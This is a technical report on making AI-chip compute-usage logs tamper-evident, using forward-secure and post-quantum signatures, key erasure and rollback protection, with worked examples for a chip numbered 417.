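Counting also changes how the verifier judges entries. TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, a guide for firmware developers, forbids putting changing data such as the clock or the boot count into the registers. The rule makes sense for start-up software because two identical machines should give identical values, and disk encryption may unlock only if the registers hold the expected ones. A usage log consists almost entirely of changing data, so there can be no list of approved log heads. The verifier instead has to check that the counter never falls and never rises faster than the chip can work.

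A usage log should also handle gaps differently from IMA. When IMA detects that somebody may have bypassed it, or runs out of memory for a new entry, it extends the register with a random number and discards the number. Every later replay then fails until the machine restarts. In a log that continues across restarts, this would make all later entries impossible to verify, and an owner with something to hide could trigger it on purpose. The logging processor should instead sign a loss entry, as it does after an overload, and continue logging. If it cannot sign anything, the missing regular readings reveal the gap. An event log can normally go a week without new entries, but a usage log that should gain one every minute would be 10,080 entries short.

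## Changing signing keys and erasing the old ones

Suppose chip 417's logging processor signs every entry with the same key, and the owner extracts that key after two years. The owner can then lower any reading from those two years, recompute the hash chain and sign the new log heads. The new history will conflict with any anchors the verifier already holds, but if the chip's anchors were late or lost, the verifier can't use them to detect the change.

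A stolen key also weakens the genuine entries as evidence. In *Efficient Generic Forward-Secure Signatures with an Unbounded Number of Time Periods*, Malkin, Micciancio and Miner (2002) point out that a dishonest signer can leak its own key to disown something it signed. A log owner whose entries reveal an undeclared training run could publish the key and claim that someone else forged those entries.

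The usual defence is to change the key often and erase each old one. A log has forward security if stealing today's key doesn't let the thief forge entries from earlier periods.

### The key ratchet

A key ratchet computes each key from the one before:

k_{i+1} = PRF(k_i, constant)

A pseudorandom function (PRF) combines a key with an input to give an output that looks random to anyone without the key. A common choice is HMAC, a MAC built from a hash function. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Li, 2019) describes the usual cycle, in which the device authenticates entry i with k_i, computes k_{i+1} and deletes k_i. The constant used as the PRF's input can be public because only the key needs to be secret.

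The function must be easy to compute forwards and infeasible to reverse. A toy version squares the key and keeps the remainder after dividing by 77. If the first key is 5, the next three are 25, 9 and 4. Going back from 4 means finding a square root in this arithmetic, which is easy for 77 but as hard as factoring if 77 is replaced by a number with hundreds of digits.

A thief who takes k_500 can compute all later keys but no earlier ones, so the thief can forge entry 500 and everything after it, but not entries 1 to 499. Entry 500 is at risk even if the processor has already written it, because its key still exists. The thief can also delete old entries but cannot forge replacements, so a deletion in the middle leaves a gap. Deleting the newest entries leaves no gap, so it can be detected only if a combined tag covers the whole log.

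Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee named this property forward integrity in 1997. Their design also numbers the entries so that the verifier can detect deletions and reordering. KennyLoggings, the system that authenticates Linux records before queueing them, follows the same design.

### Schneier and Kelsey's audit log

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, combined a ratchet with a hash chain and encryption. The untrusted machine shares a starting key, A_0, with a trusted machine elsewhere. It then writes entry j as follows:

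1. Derive an encryption key from A_j and the entry's type, and encrypt the entry.
2. Add the encrypted entry and its type to the hash chain.
3. Compute a MAC of the new chain value with A_j.
4. Hash A_j to get A_{j+1}, and overwrite A_j.

The trusted machine can recompute every key from A_0, so it can read and check the whole log. It can also give an auditor the encryption keys for certain types of entry. The auditor can read those entries but can't forge any, because nobody can compute A_j from an encryption key. An inspector could use this to read the fault entries in a compute log without seeing job descriptions.

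When a log begins, the machine sends A_0 to the trusted machine and waits for a signed reply. If none arrives by a deadline, it writes a closing entry with the reason. Without this step, an intruder could delete an entire log and claim that the reply never came.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that nothing protects entries written after a takeover. An intruder can leave the old entries alone and keep adding plausible new ones, or record a fake break-in hours after the real one. They also point out that the problem disappears if the logging machine has a fast and reliable connection to the trusted machine, because it can send each entry immediately. A ratchet is for machines that can report only from time to time, and it matters more the longer they go between reports.

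### Letting others check without letting them forge

The trusted machine never erases A_0, so it can forge any entry in the log. This is the usual problem with MACs between treaty partners. Schneier and Kelsey suggest splitting A_0 among several machines so that no single one can rebuild it, but a large enough group of these machines could still forge entries together.

*Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) separates creating a log from verifying it, so anyone can check entries without being able to create them. This requires public-key signatures. In *Constructing a Confidential, Authenticated, Forward Secure and Offline Logging Scheme*, van der Veeken (2018) considers most public-key methods too demanding for small devices, but a logging processor that signs once a minute has plenty of time for them.

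Ross Anderson proposed a simple forward-secure signature scheme. The signer makes a key pair for every period in advance, publishes the public keys, and deletes each private key when its period ends. With hourly keys, five years would take 43,800 private keys, or 1.4 MB at 32 bytes each. The processor would need to protect all of that memory and be able to erase any part of it.

### A tree of hourly keys

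A tree needs far less storage. In what Malkin and colleagues call the sum construction, the public key never changes, and the processor generates most private keys only when it needs them. A tree for the four hours from 12:00 to 16:00 looks like this:

```
              root
           /        \
      N12-13        N14-15
      /    \        /    \
    K12    K13    K14    K15
```

K12 is the public key for the hour starting at 12:00, and N12-13 is the hash of K12 and K13. The verifier registers the root as chip 417's public key.

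To set up the tree, the processor picks a random seed and expands it into two seeds, one for each half. It expands each of these into seeds for the individual hours, then generates a key pair from each hour's seed. After computing the root, it erases every secret except the private key for 12:00 and the seeds it will need next.

| Hour starting | Private key in use | Seeds still stored |
|---|---|---|
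| 12:00 | 12:00 | 13:00, and the 14:00–16:00 half |
| 13:00 | 13:00 | The 14:00–16:00 half |
| 14:00 | 14:00 | 15:00 |
| 15:00 | 15:00 | None |

At 14:00 the processor expands the right half's seed into seeds for 14:00 and 15:00 and generates the 14:00 private key. It then erases the right half's seed and the 13:00 private key, so it no longer holds anything that could produce an earlier key.

A signature made at 14:05 consists of an ordinary signature plus K14, K15 and N12-13. The verifier checks the ordinary signature with K14, then uses K15 and N12-13 as an inclusion proof that K14 belongs under the root.

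The cryptocurrency Cardano uses this construction to sign blocks. Input Output's *KES* specifies a tree six levels deep, with Ed25519 as the ordinary signature, and describes two formats. The original signature carries both hashes at every level, while the compact one leaves out whatever the verifier can compute. Ed25519 has 32-byte keys and 64-byte signatures, so the formulas of Malkin and colleagues give these sizes:

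| Periods | Levels | Original signature | Compact signature | Stored signing key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (the example) | 2 | 192 bytes | 160 bytes | 224 bytes |
| 64 (Cardano) | 6 | 448 bytes | 288 bytes | 608 bytes |
| 16,384 (hourly, over one year) | 14 | 960 bytes | 544 bytes | 1,376 bytes |
| 65,536 (hourly, over five years) | 16 | 1,088 bytes | 608 bytes | 1,568 bytes |

The public key is always 32 bytes. Five years of hourly keys therefore need about 1.6 KB of protected memory instead of 1.4 MB.

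A 608-byte signature on every reading would increase chip 417's log from 74 MB a year to 360 MB. In a design based on general principles, the processor can instead write the hour's public key and its 16 hashes once an hour, and put only the ordinary 64-byte signature on each entry. The hourly records add less than 5 MB a year.

Time is a bigger constraint than size. The processor has to generate all 65,536 key pairs before it can compute the root, which would take 1.8 hours at a tenth of a second per key pair. Halfway through the tree's life, it has to rebuild the right half, which would take 55 minutes. Malkin and colleagues show how to spread this work over earlier periods in exchange for a larger signing key.

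A fixed tree also covers only a limited number of periods. Cardano allows 62 periods of about 36 hours, so operators have to replace their keys every 93 days. Malkin and colleagues' full scheme avoids a fixed limit by using a small upper tree to sign the roots of lower trees, each twice as large as the last. Signatures grow slowly as the chip gets older, and the verifier checks two ordinary signatures instead of one. The scheme would suit an accelerator whose working life nobody knows in advance.

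### Hourly keys and a theft at 14:20

Suppose the owner opens chip 417's logging processor at 14:20 and copies its memory. The copy contains the 14:00 private key and the seed for 15:00.

| Entries | Position after the theft |
|---|---|
| Before 14:00 | Sound, because the keys no longer exist |
| 14:00 to 14:20 | Genuine when written, but the owner can replace them |
| After 14:20 | The owner can write anything, in this hour and all later ones |

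The verifier has to doubt everything from 14:00 onwards. The 20 minutes before the theft contain 20 entries and, at the chip's usual pace, 960 units of work.

Keys should change often enough that the work exposed by a theft is small compared with the limit the verifier is checking. In the worst case, the owner steals the keys of all 10,000 chips just before they change. With hourly keys, the owner could then rewrite the records of at most 7.1 × 10^22 operations from before the theft, or 0.7% of the European threshold. Daily keys would expose 17% of the threshold, and weekly keys 120%, enough for an entire training run.

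Shorter periods make signatures only slightly longer. Changing keys every minute for five years requires a tree with 22 levels and 800-byte signatures, but generating the 4.2 million key pairs would take almost five days. In the "product" construction of Malkin and colleagues, each hourly key could instead sign the root of a small tree of minute keys, which the processor generates when the hour begins.

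The example assumes that the verifier knows when the theft happened. *New Methods and Abstractions for RSA Based Forward Secure* (2022) discusses DigiNotar, a certificate issuer that intruders broke into in 2011. With forward-secure signatures, browsers could have rejected its certificates from the attack onwards and kept accepting earlier ones for a while, but they would still have needed a cautious estimate of when the attack happened.

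A log owner who extracts the signing key from its own processor won't disclose when it did so. If inspectors find the processor's enclosure intact on 1 February and broken on 1 March, they have to doubt every entry from February, whether the keys changed hourly or daily. Anchors don't remove that doubt, because an owner with the current key can sign false readings and anchor them on schedule. January's entries remain sound because the keys that signed them were erased before anyone opened the enclosure.

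Short periods are therefore most useful if there is evidence of when the theft happened. If a tamper sensor triggers, the logging processor should sign an alarm entry and then change its key without waiting for the next hourly change. A thief who gets in afterwards can delete the alarm but can't replace it with an ordinary reading.

Chips can also protect each other's logs when anchors are slow. Schneier and Kelsey describe machines that exchange chain values and record what they receive. If chips 417 and 418 did this every hour, an owner who rewrote one log would have to rewrite the other too.

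### Whether silicon can forget

Forward security depends on erasing old keys. Schneier and Kelsey assume that the machine can irretrievably delete a key from short-term memory, but a log owner with a laboratory and years of access to the hardware can try to recover deleted keys.

Small processors usually keep working data in static RAM (SRAM), which software can overwrite in place. SRAM normally loses its contents soon after the power goes off, but cooling slows the loss, and some chips hold data for seconds or minutes at tens of degrees below freezing. A cell that has held the same bit for years can also age unevenly, so its value at power-up may hint at that bit.

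Regularly overwriting the keys prevents most of this. If the processor replaced the 13:00 key at 14:00, cooling the chip at 14:20 preserves only the 14:00 key. Cooling is a greater risk if a tamper-responsive enclosure only cuts the power, so the enclosure should overwrite the keys before cutting it.

Software can also leave copies of a key behind. The key passes through registers and temporary buffers when the processor uses it, and a compiler may remove an instruction that overwrites a buffer because the program never reads that buffer again. Designers therefore have to check the compiled code as well as the source.

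Old keys are much harder to erase from flash memory. It can't overwrite a small piece of data in place, so its controller writes the new version somewhere else and erases the old block later. Wear levelling, which spreads writes evenly to make the memory last longer, can leave old versions in place for a long time. Changing the key every hour would produce 8,760 versions a year. The damage from a theft depends on the oldest version still in memory, because the thief can compute every later key from it.

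The processor can safely store its key state in flash if it encrypts the state with a key held in battery-backed SRAM and replaces that key whenever the state changes. The old copies in flash then become unreadable, so only the 32-byte encryption key needs reliable erasure, but the log depends on a battery.

Backups conflict with erasing old keys. Cardano's *KES Agent* explains that the Cardano software reads the signing key from disk by default. The agent instead holds the key in locked memory, which the operating system never copies to disk, and deletes the old key when a period ends. Operators must also turn off swap files, hibernation and core dumps, because each can write memory to disk. A restart would lose the key, so the system supports backup agents on other machines.

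Every backup has to advance and erase its key on the same schedule as the original. It would be better if a logging processor couldn't export its key at all, because the log owner would run the backups. If the processor fails, the verifier can treat the failure as a chip replacement, with a closing reading and a new baseline. Saved copies of the processor's whole memory are just as dangerous as key backups, since restoring one also restores the old key.

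Fuses are tiny links in a chip that the manufacturer or owner can burn once to store a bit. Burning the remaining links in a stored key turns every bit into a 1, which destroys the key, but those fuses can't then store another. Hourly 256-bit seeds for five years would take 11.2 million fuses, while twenty quarterly seeds would take only 5,120, so fuses could support rare changes. The designer would have to show that nobody with a microscope can tell the original burns from the later ones.

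### Keys that the chip can recompute

Even perfect erasure fails if the chip still holds the information needed to derive the key again. Suppose the processor derives k_0 from a secret in its fuses, then ratchets forward once an hour and erases each old key. An owner who reads the fuses in hour 6,000 can compute k_0 and run the ratchet forward to k_5,000, even though the processor erased its own copy of that key.

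A physically unclonable function (PUF) has the same problem. It derives a secret from small manufacturing differences between chips, such as the value each SRAM cell tends to take at power-up. A PUF protects a chip well while the chip is switched off, because there is no stored key to steal. But the PUF produces the same secret at every start, so any key that depends only on that secret can be derived again after it is erased.

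The processor should therefore start each ratchet or key tree with fresh random bits from a hardware generator and erase them after use. It can still use the fuse or PUF secret to prove that each new public key belongs to chip 417. The verifier must register each public key when the processor creates it. Otherwise, an owner who later extracted the identity secret could create a second set of keys and sign an alternative history with them.

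### Caliptra's key vault

Caliptra is an open-source security block that chip designers can build into data-centre processors and accelerators. Microsoft started it in 2022 with AMD, Google and Nvidia. The complete subsystem has about 1.64 million logic gates, and around 62% of the logic handles cryptography and key storage. Assuming four transistors per gate, the subsystem would add less than 0.01% to the H100's 80 billion transistors.

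CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* 2.1 specification places device secrets in a key vault that software can't read, and the hardware uses the keys on the firmware's behalf. For the most valuable secrets, the specification assumes that an attacker controls all of the chip's updatable firmware, including Caliptra's own. This protection is useful for a usage log because a firmware flaw that worked on every chip could otherwise expose 10,000 signing keys at once.

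The Caliptra specification treats attacks that open the chip's package as out of scope, although it recommends shielding the fuses. A state that owns the accelerators could attempt such an attack, so a log that has to withstand one needs protection beyond what Caliptra guarantees.

Caliptra's main keys are also recomputable by design. Its start-up code derives them from fuse values, which CHIPS Alliance lists as a 512-bit device seed and 256 bits of "field entropy". This suits identity keys, because a device's identity has to survive restarts, but it is wrong for log keys. Firmware could keep the current log key in the vault and clear that key every hour, but the vault loses its contents without power, so the log would still need erasable storage that lasts through a power cut.

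Caliptra's key ladder is also a chain of keys, but it is designed to keep earlier keys available, whereas a forward-secure log must make them impossible to derive from its current state. Each step in the ladder corresponds to a firmware security version, a number that rises when an update fixes a serious flaw. Newer firmware can derive the keys of older versions and decrypt data encrypted with them, but older firmware can't derive newer keys.

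Version 2.1 also supports OCP L.O.C.K., a scheme for managing the keys of encrypted storage drives. The specification lists a "ratchet seed" for L.O.C.K., stored in fuses, among the protected assets. L.O.C.K. is closer to what a log needs, since one of its purposes is to make old data unreadable by destroying a key.

### Evidence that a key has gone

A verifier can't directly confirm that every copy of a key has been erased. Each time it changes keys, the processor could sign an entry stating that it has erased the previous one, but malicious firmware could sign the same statement without erasing anything. The entry is useful only if the verifier has other reasons to trust the firmware and the circuits.

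An open design supplies some of those reasons, because reviewers can check that the key has no route out of the vault and that the update procedure overwrites every copy. Measured boot can then show that chip 417 runs the reviewed firmware. Neither the review nor measured boot shows whether the factory built the reviewed circuit, or whether the chip's memory cells retain traces of old data.

A laboratory can test chips for those traces. The verifier picks chips at random from the fleet, removes them without warning and tries to recover keys from past periods. It can check any candidate key against the public keys in the log. If 5% of the chips still held an old key that the laboratory could recover, a sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one such chip. The test destroys the chips, and the owner would want to be sure that the laboratory couldn't also recover model weights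 or other secrets.

A processor with a small, known amount of memory allows a less destructive check. The verifier fills the whole memory with random data, then asks for a hash of that data combined with a new nonce. A processor that had kept even a 32-byte key would not have room for all the data, so it could not compute the hash without outside help. Inspectors would have to be present to cut off its other connections. The check also wipes the current signing key, so it would have to take place just before the processor registers a new one.

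## Signatures that must hold for decades

Erasing an old signing key protects the log only if nobody can recompute that key from the matching public key. Ordinary computers can't feasibly do this for RSA or for elliptic-curve signatures such as Ed25519, but a large quantum computer could, using an algorithm Peter Shor published in 1994. An elliptic-curve public key is calculated from the private key, and Shor's algorithm can reverse that calculation.

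A dispute over a compute log may start long after the computation it records. A treaty partner might ask in 2045 about a training run from 2027, when the log would still contain every hourly public key from 2027. An owner with a quantum computer could work out the private key for any hour, lower the readings and sign them again, even though the logging processor erased its copy of the key 18 years earlier.

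Nobody has built such a computer, but estimates of the size it needs are falling. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) estimates that breaking a 256-bit curve, about the size Ed25519 uses, would take 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates. A logical qubit is an error-corrected unit of quantum memory made from many physical qubits, and Toffoli gates are the operations that take up most of the running time. A 2017 estimate was 2,330 logical qubits and 230 billion gates. According to *Quantum Horizon* (2026), the newer estimate means fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, while 2026 hardware has about 1,000 to 1,200. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) reports a Caltech estimate of as few as 10,000 physical qubits for machines that use movable atoms.

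In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its plan for replacing the vulnerable algorithms, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner et al., 2026). The plan deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030 (Ivezic, 2026, *NIST IR 8547 Final*). Federal agencies have a 2031 deadline (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*). Many chips that enter service now will still be running then.

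### What old anchors still protect

Cooper, Apon and colleagues (2020), in *Recommendation for Stateful Hash-Based Signature Schemes*, expect quantum computers to break the older signature standards but not hash functions. An anchor the verifier received in 2027 should therefore still commit the owner in 2045 to every entry made before it. The owner could forge a signature on a false entry, but couldn't construct a false history that produces the same log head. Entries made after the last anchor the verifier kept can still be rewritten, and, as with any stolen key, anchors don't protect new entries.

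Anchors also become weaker evidence for third parties. A log head is only 32 bytes, and only its signature proves that the logging processor made it. Once anyone with a quantum computer can forge that signature, the owner can accuse the verifier of inventing the anchor. Elliptic-curve signatures from witnesses would have the same problem. Several parties who distrust each other can solve this by keeping copies of the anchors from the start. Storing one fleet root an hour takes only 280 KB a year.

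### A one-time signature from hash chains

Signatures can also be built from hash functions alone. A toy version signs a single digit from 0 to 3. Its hash function squares a number and keeps the remainder after dividing by 3,233. The processor picks two secrets, 100 and 400, and hashes each of them three times:

| | Secret | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps (public) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit chain | 100 | 301 | 77 | 2,696 |
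| Checksum chain | 400 | 1,583 | 314 | 1,606 |

To sign a 1, the processor reveals 301, the value after one step of the digit chain. The checksum is 3 minus the digit, or 2, so the processor also reveals 314, the value after two steps of the checksum chain. The verifier hashes 301 twice more to get 2,696 and 314 once more to get 1,606, which match the public key.

The checksum stops the owner from changing the digit. Anyone can turn the signed 1 into a 2 on the digit chain by hashing 301 to get 77. But the checksum would then fall from 2 to 1, and signing a checksum of 1 requires the value before 314 on the checksum chain. With a real hash function, nobody can work backwards from 314 to find that value.

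In practice, a signature covers the hash of a whole entry. Cooper and colleagues use the short hash 63F1E90B as an example. Each of its eight hexadecimal digits has a value from 0 to 15, with A to F standing for 10 to 15. The digits fall short of 15 by 9, 12, 0, 14, 1, 6, 15 and 4, which add up to a checksum of 61, or 3D in hexadecimal. A separate chain signs each of the eight hash digits and two checksum digits, so the signature uses ten chains. A SHA-256 hash has 64 digits and a three-digit checksum, so its signature contains 67 values of 32 bytes each.

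### Why each key can sign only once

Suppose the processor signs a 1 and later signs a 3 with the same toy key. The checksum of 3 is 0, so the new signature reveals 2,696 and 400. The owner now has the digit chain from 301 onwards and the whole checksum chain. The owner can hash 301 to get 77 and 400 to get 1,583, which together are a valid signature on 2, a value the processor never signed.

The same weakness affects full-size signatures. Cooper and colleagues warn that two signatures from one key make it feasible to forge signatures on arbitrary messages. With 67 chains, a rough calculation gives ten billion to ten trillion hashes of work. A machine that computes a billion hashes a second would finish ten trillion in less than three hours.

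### A tree of one-time keys

A signer needs many one-time keys but wants a single public key. The Leighton-Micali Signature (LMS) and the eXtended Merkle Signature Scheme (XMSS) both use a Merkle tree like the tree of hourly keys, but with a one-time key at each leaf. The root is again the long-term public key.

A signature contains the index of the leaf, the revealed chain values, a random value that the signer hashed with the message, and the hashes needed to compute the root. The verifier finishes each chain to recover the one-time public key, then computes the root as in an inclusion proof. The processor uses the leaves in order and stores the index of the next unused one. This index is the signer's "state", which is why LMS and XMSS are called stateful.

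Neither standard scheme gives forward security by itself. Under NIST SP 800-208 (Cooper et al.), the processor derives every one-time key in a tree from one secret seed. An owner who extracts the seed can compute the keys for past signatures as well as future ones.

### The signature budget

A tree of height 20 has 2^20 leaves, so it can make 1,048,576 signatures before the key runs out.

| Height | Signatures | Lifetime at one a minute | Lifetime at one an hour |
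|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 hours | 43 days |
| 15 | 32,768 | 23 days | 3.7 years |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2 years | 120 years |
| 25 | 33,554,432 | 64 years | 3,800 years |

A signature's size depends on the tree's height, the hash length and the number of bits each chain signs. Longer chains sign more bits each, which makes the signature smaller but requires more hashing. The sizes below follow from the parameters in SP 800-208, and the hash counts are estimates for trees of height 20.

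| Parameter set | Signature | Hashes to sign | Hashes to set up the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMS, 256-bit hash, 4 bits a chain (N32_W4) | 2,828 bytes | 570 | 1.1 billion |
| LMS, 256-bit hash, 8 bits a chain (N32_W8) | 1,772 bytes | 4,400 | 9.1 billion |
| LMS, 192-bit hash, 8 bits a chain (N24_W8) | 1,140 bytes | 3,300 | 7.0 billion |
| XMSS-SHA2_20_256 | 2,820 bytes | 1,600 | 3.5 billion |

A processor that computes a million hashes a second would sign in under five milliseconds with any of these, but would take between 19 minutes and two and a half hours to set up the tree. To sign quickly, it also needs the tree's inner hashes, which take up 67 MB. These hashes aren't secret, and a wrong one only makes the signature invalid, so the owner's server can store them.

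The 192-bit parameter sets produce smaller signatures but give the verifier less protection. Cooper and colleagues note that a signer with enormous computing resources might be able to create one signature that is valid for two different messages, using about 2^96 hashes. Even if each hash took only one operation, the example fleet would need 127 years at full speed, and the owner would also need to control the key. A log that must last for decades can avoid this concern by using 256-bit hashes, which add about 600 bytes to each signature with 8-bit chains.

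Signing every minute with the 2,828-byte set would increase chip 417's log from 74 MB a year to 1.5 GB. The processor can instead sign one log head an hour, which covers all 60 entries in the chain. The year's log would then be 65 MB, less than with an Ed25519 signature on every entry. However, up to an hour of entries would be unsigned at any time, and the owner could rewrite them if the processor lost its log head. A hybrid avoids this by keeping Ed25519 on each entry for immediate protection and adding the hourly hash-based signature for long-term protection. The log would then take up 98 MB a year.

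### Trees that sign other trees

A multi-level scheme shortens the setup. The leaves of a top tree sign the roots of lower trees, and the leaves of the lower trees sign messages. LMS allows up to eight levels and XMSS up to twelve. With two levels of height 10, the processor prepares 2,048 one-time keys at the start instead of a million, which takes about two seconds at the same speed. It then makes a new lower tree after every 1,024 signatures. With the 4-bit LMS set, a signature grows to 5,076 bytes because it includes two one-time signatures, but the log can store the upper signature just once for each lower tree.

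Two levels can also restore forward security, in a design that this report bases on general principles. Five years of hourly signatures need 1,369 lower trees of height 5, each with its own random seed. At the start, the top tree signs all the lower roots, and the processor then erases the top tree's seed. It erases each lower seed after that tree's 32 signatures. A thief could forge past signatures from at most the last 32 hours. The remaining seeds take up no more than 44 KB.

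### What SP 800-208 requires

US federal systems may use LMS and XMSS only under strict conditions, because a signer that loses its place may reuse a key. Cooper and colleagues set these rules for the device that signs:

- It must be dedicated hardware with at least Level 3 physical security under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules.
- It must not export private keys, even in encrypted form.
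- Before it releases a signature or accepts another request, it must advance the index and save it in memory that keeps its contents without power.
- Its source of random numbers must be inside the device.

The ban on exporting keys is a problem for companies that need backups. If a signing device fails, its unused keys are lost, but copying them to a second device risks using one twice. In November 2024, Moody announced in *Update on SP 800-208* that NIST would revise the rule. NIST's *Stateful Hash-Based Signatures*, a project page updated in April 2025, confirms that the revision would allow export with safeguards. Wheeler's thread *Status of XMSS Test Vectors and support for BC/DR* records that in December 2025 NIST's Hamilton Silberg described a method for moving unused portions of a tree between devices. He expected a white paper in early 2026, followed by a revised standard. The revision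 was still at the planning stage in April 2026, when ICMC's *Making Stateful Hash-Based Signatures Usable* (2026) advertised a talk on NIST's plans and timetable.

A logging processor doesn't need the relaxation, since it shouldn't export its key anyway. Backing up one-time keys would be even more dangerous, because the log owner benefits from using a key twice.

### An index that must never go back

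If the hash-based key signs only hourly log heads, its signature index also works as a sequence number, so head number 9,120 should carry index 9,120. The processor should use a different key to answer the verifier's nonces, because each answer would otherwise use up an index and the two numbers would no longer match.

A missing index needs an explanation. The owner may have withheld a signature, or the processor may have skipped a key after a fault. Power cuts can also cause gaps. *Hash-based Signatures* (Wiggers, 2026), a draft guide to managing the state, describes signers that reserve a block of indexes, mark it all as used, and then work through it in temporary memory. This saves writes to permanent memory, but a power cut loses the rest of the block. After a restart, the processor should sign an entry that lists the lost indexes.

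The owner could exhaust the key by repeatedly restarting the processor. If the processor reserves 24 indexes at a time, a tree of height 20 lasts for 43,690 restarts. Restarting once a minute would use it up in about 30 days. The processor can avoid this by reserving one index at a time, since it signs only once an hour.

A repeated index is much worse than a gap. Suppose chip 417's counter reads 815,280 units at 15:00 and the processor signs that head with index 9,120. The owner then restores the processor's memory from 14:30, leaves the chip idle, and gets a second signature with index 9,120 and a counter of 813,840. With an elliptic-curve key, the owner would have two processor-signed histories to choose from. With LMS or XMSS, the owner could also forge a third history for that hour with any counter reading, without using the processor.

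Reusing a key does more damage higher in a multi-level tree. If the processor signs two lower roots with the same top key, the owner can forge a signature on a lower tree that the owner created. All 1,024 signatures from that tree would then pass verification.

Wiggers points out that a verifier that has every signature can easily spot a repeated index. But, as with any fork, a log owner will show only one of the two heads if it can, so the verifier needs the 15:00 head as an anchor before the owner can replace it. The processor also needs an index that the owner can't restore to an earlier value.

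Tying each index to a particular hour offers some protection. After a restart, the processor would wait for the next hour before signing, so restoring its memory wouldn't make it reuse a key. The scheme wastes the indexes assigned to hours when the chip is off, and it fails if the owner can set the processor's clock back.

### ML-DSA and SLH-DSA

NIST has also standardised two quantum-resistant schemes that don't need an index. ML-DSA relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA uses only hash functions. It has a multi-level tree with so many leaves that the signer can pick one without recording which ones have been used, and the key at each leaf stays secure if it is occasionally reused.

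| Scheme | Public key | Signature | Added to one chip's log each year, signing hourly |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMS, height 20, N32_W4 | 56 bytes | 2,828 bytes | 25 MB |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes | 21 MB |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | 41 MB |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes | 69 MB |
| SLH-DSA-256s | 64 bytes | 29,792 bytes | 261 MB |

ML-DSA usually takes less than a millisecond to sign on an ordinary computer. SLH-DSA-128s needs about two million hashes for each signature, which would take about two seconds on the processor in the earlier example. Signing once an hour would use less than 0.1% of the processor's time, but signing once a minute would use 3% and add 4.1 GB a year to each chip's log.

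SLH-DSA is the better choice for hourly log heads. A rollback would still let the owner rewrite recent history but not forge signatures, and SLH-DSA doesn't depend on newer lattice assumptions. ML-DSA suits a log that needs a quantum-resistant signature on every entry. Wiggers likewise recommends stateless schemes for most applications.

A version of SLH-DSA with shorter signatures may suit logs even better. In 2026 NIST published draft SP 800-230, which proposes six such parameter sets, each limited to 2^24 signatures per key. At one signature a minute, a key would last 32 years. NIST intends these sets for software, firmware and certificates, not for general use.

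LMS best suits devices that must check signatures quickly with little code. In the discussion after Moody's announcement, Simo Sorce of Red Hat asked why anyone should improve LMS now that SLH-DSA exists. Sebastien Riou of PQShield answered that chips check a signature every time they start, and that LMS with up to 32,768 signatures does this faster than SLH-DSA. LMS could therefore protect the logging processor's firmware. The manufacturer would sign a few updates a year in a controlled facility, and each chip would only check them. For the log itself, LMS makes sense if SLH-DSA is too slow or large for the processor and the designer can show that the index never goes back.

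### Moving to a new key or algorithm

A log that lasts for decades will probably outlive its first algorithm. The logging processor can change keys without starting a new log, in a procedure based here on general principles:

1. The processor generates a new key pair inside its own hardware.
2. It writes a transition entry with the new public key, the algorithm's name and the sequence number at which the new key takes over.
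3. It signs this entry with both keys. The old signature shows that the change is genuine, and the new one shows that the processor holds the new private key.
4. The verifier registers the new key and keeps an anchor that covers the transition entry.
5. The processor erases the old private key and continues the same hash chain.

Nobody has to sign the old entries again, because the new key's first signature on a log head covers them too. An LMS key must have at least one unused signature left for the transition, so the processor should warn the verifier well before the key runs out of signatures.

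The log has to switch signature algorithms before anyone can break the old one. After that, an owner could forge a transition entry that hands the log to a key the owner controls. The manufacturer can prepare for a late switch by having each processor generate its next key pair in the factory and registering the hash of the public key with the verifier. The verifier would then accept only that key as the successor, even if the elliptic-curve signature could be forged. The hashes for 10,000 processors take 320 KB. Cooper and colleagues mention a similar method for certificates, the Hash Of Root Key extension.

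Firmware updates need the same protection. If the processor accepts updates signed with an elliptic-curve key, an owner with a quantum computer could forge an update that makes the processor sign false readings with the new algorithm. The code that checks updates is often fixed at manufacture, so designers have to choose a quantum-resistant signature for it before the chip ships.

A weakness in the hash function would be harder to repair, because a new signature on an old head would still depend on the old hash. Someone would have to read every stored entry, compute a new root with a different hash function, and have the processor and the witnesses sign it while the old hash was still secure. Five years of the fleet's minute-by-minute entries take up 3.7 TB, which a computer hashing 500 MB a second could process in about two hours. This works only if the old entries still exist, and the verifier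 should repeat the calculation instead of accepting the owner's result.

The limited availability of certified hardware also constrains timing. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, found that by December 2026 only 23 of 854 validation records under FIPS 140-3, the current version of the standard, covered ML-DSA or ML-KEM, a related standard for exchanging keys. Six of the 23 were for hardware security modules. The software library OpenSSL released both algorithms in April 2025 and received its certificate about 19 months later.

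## Preventing a return to an earlier log state

Each time the logging processor restarts, it must recover its latest log head, sequence number, work counter and signing key. If the owner can replace this state with an older copy, the processor will resume from that earlier point, which is called a rollback.

A processor with no permanent memory of its own must store its state elsewhere while the power is off, perhaps in a flash chip on the board or on the server's disk. It first seals the state, which means encrypting and authenticating it with a key that only the processor has. The owner can't read or edit sealed state but can copy it.

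### How an old state passes every check

Suppose the owner copies chip 417's sealed state at 14:00, when the work counter reads 812,400 units. The chip works until 14:50, bringing the counter to 814,800. The owner then restarts the chip with the 14:00 copy. The processor decrypts the copy, verifies its authentication tag, and continues from 812,400 with the old log head.

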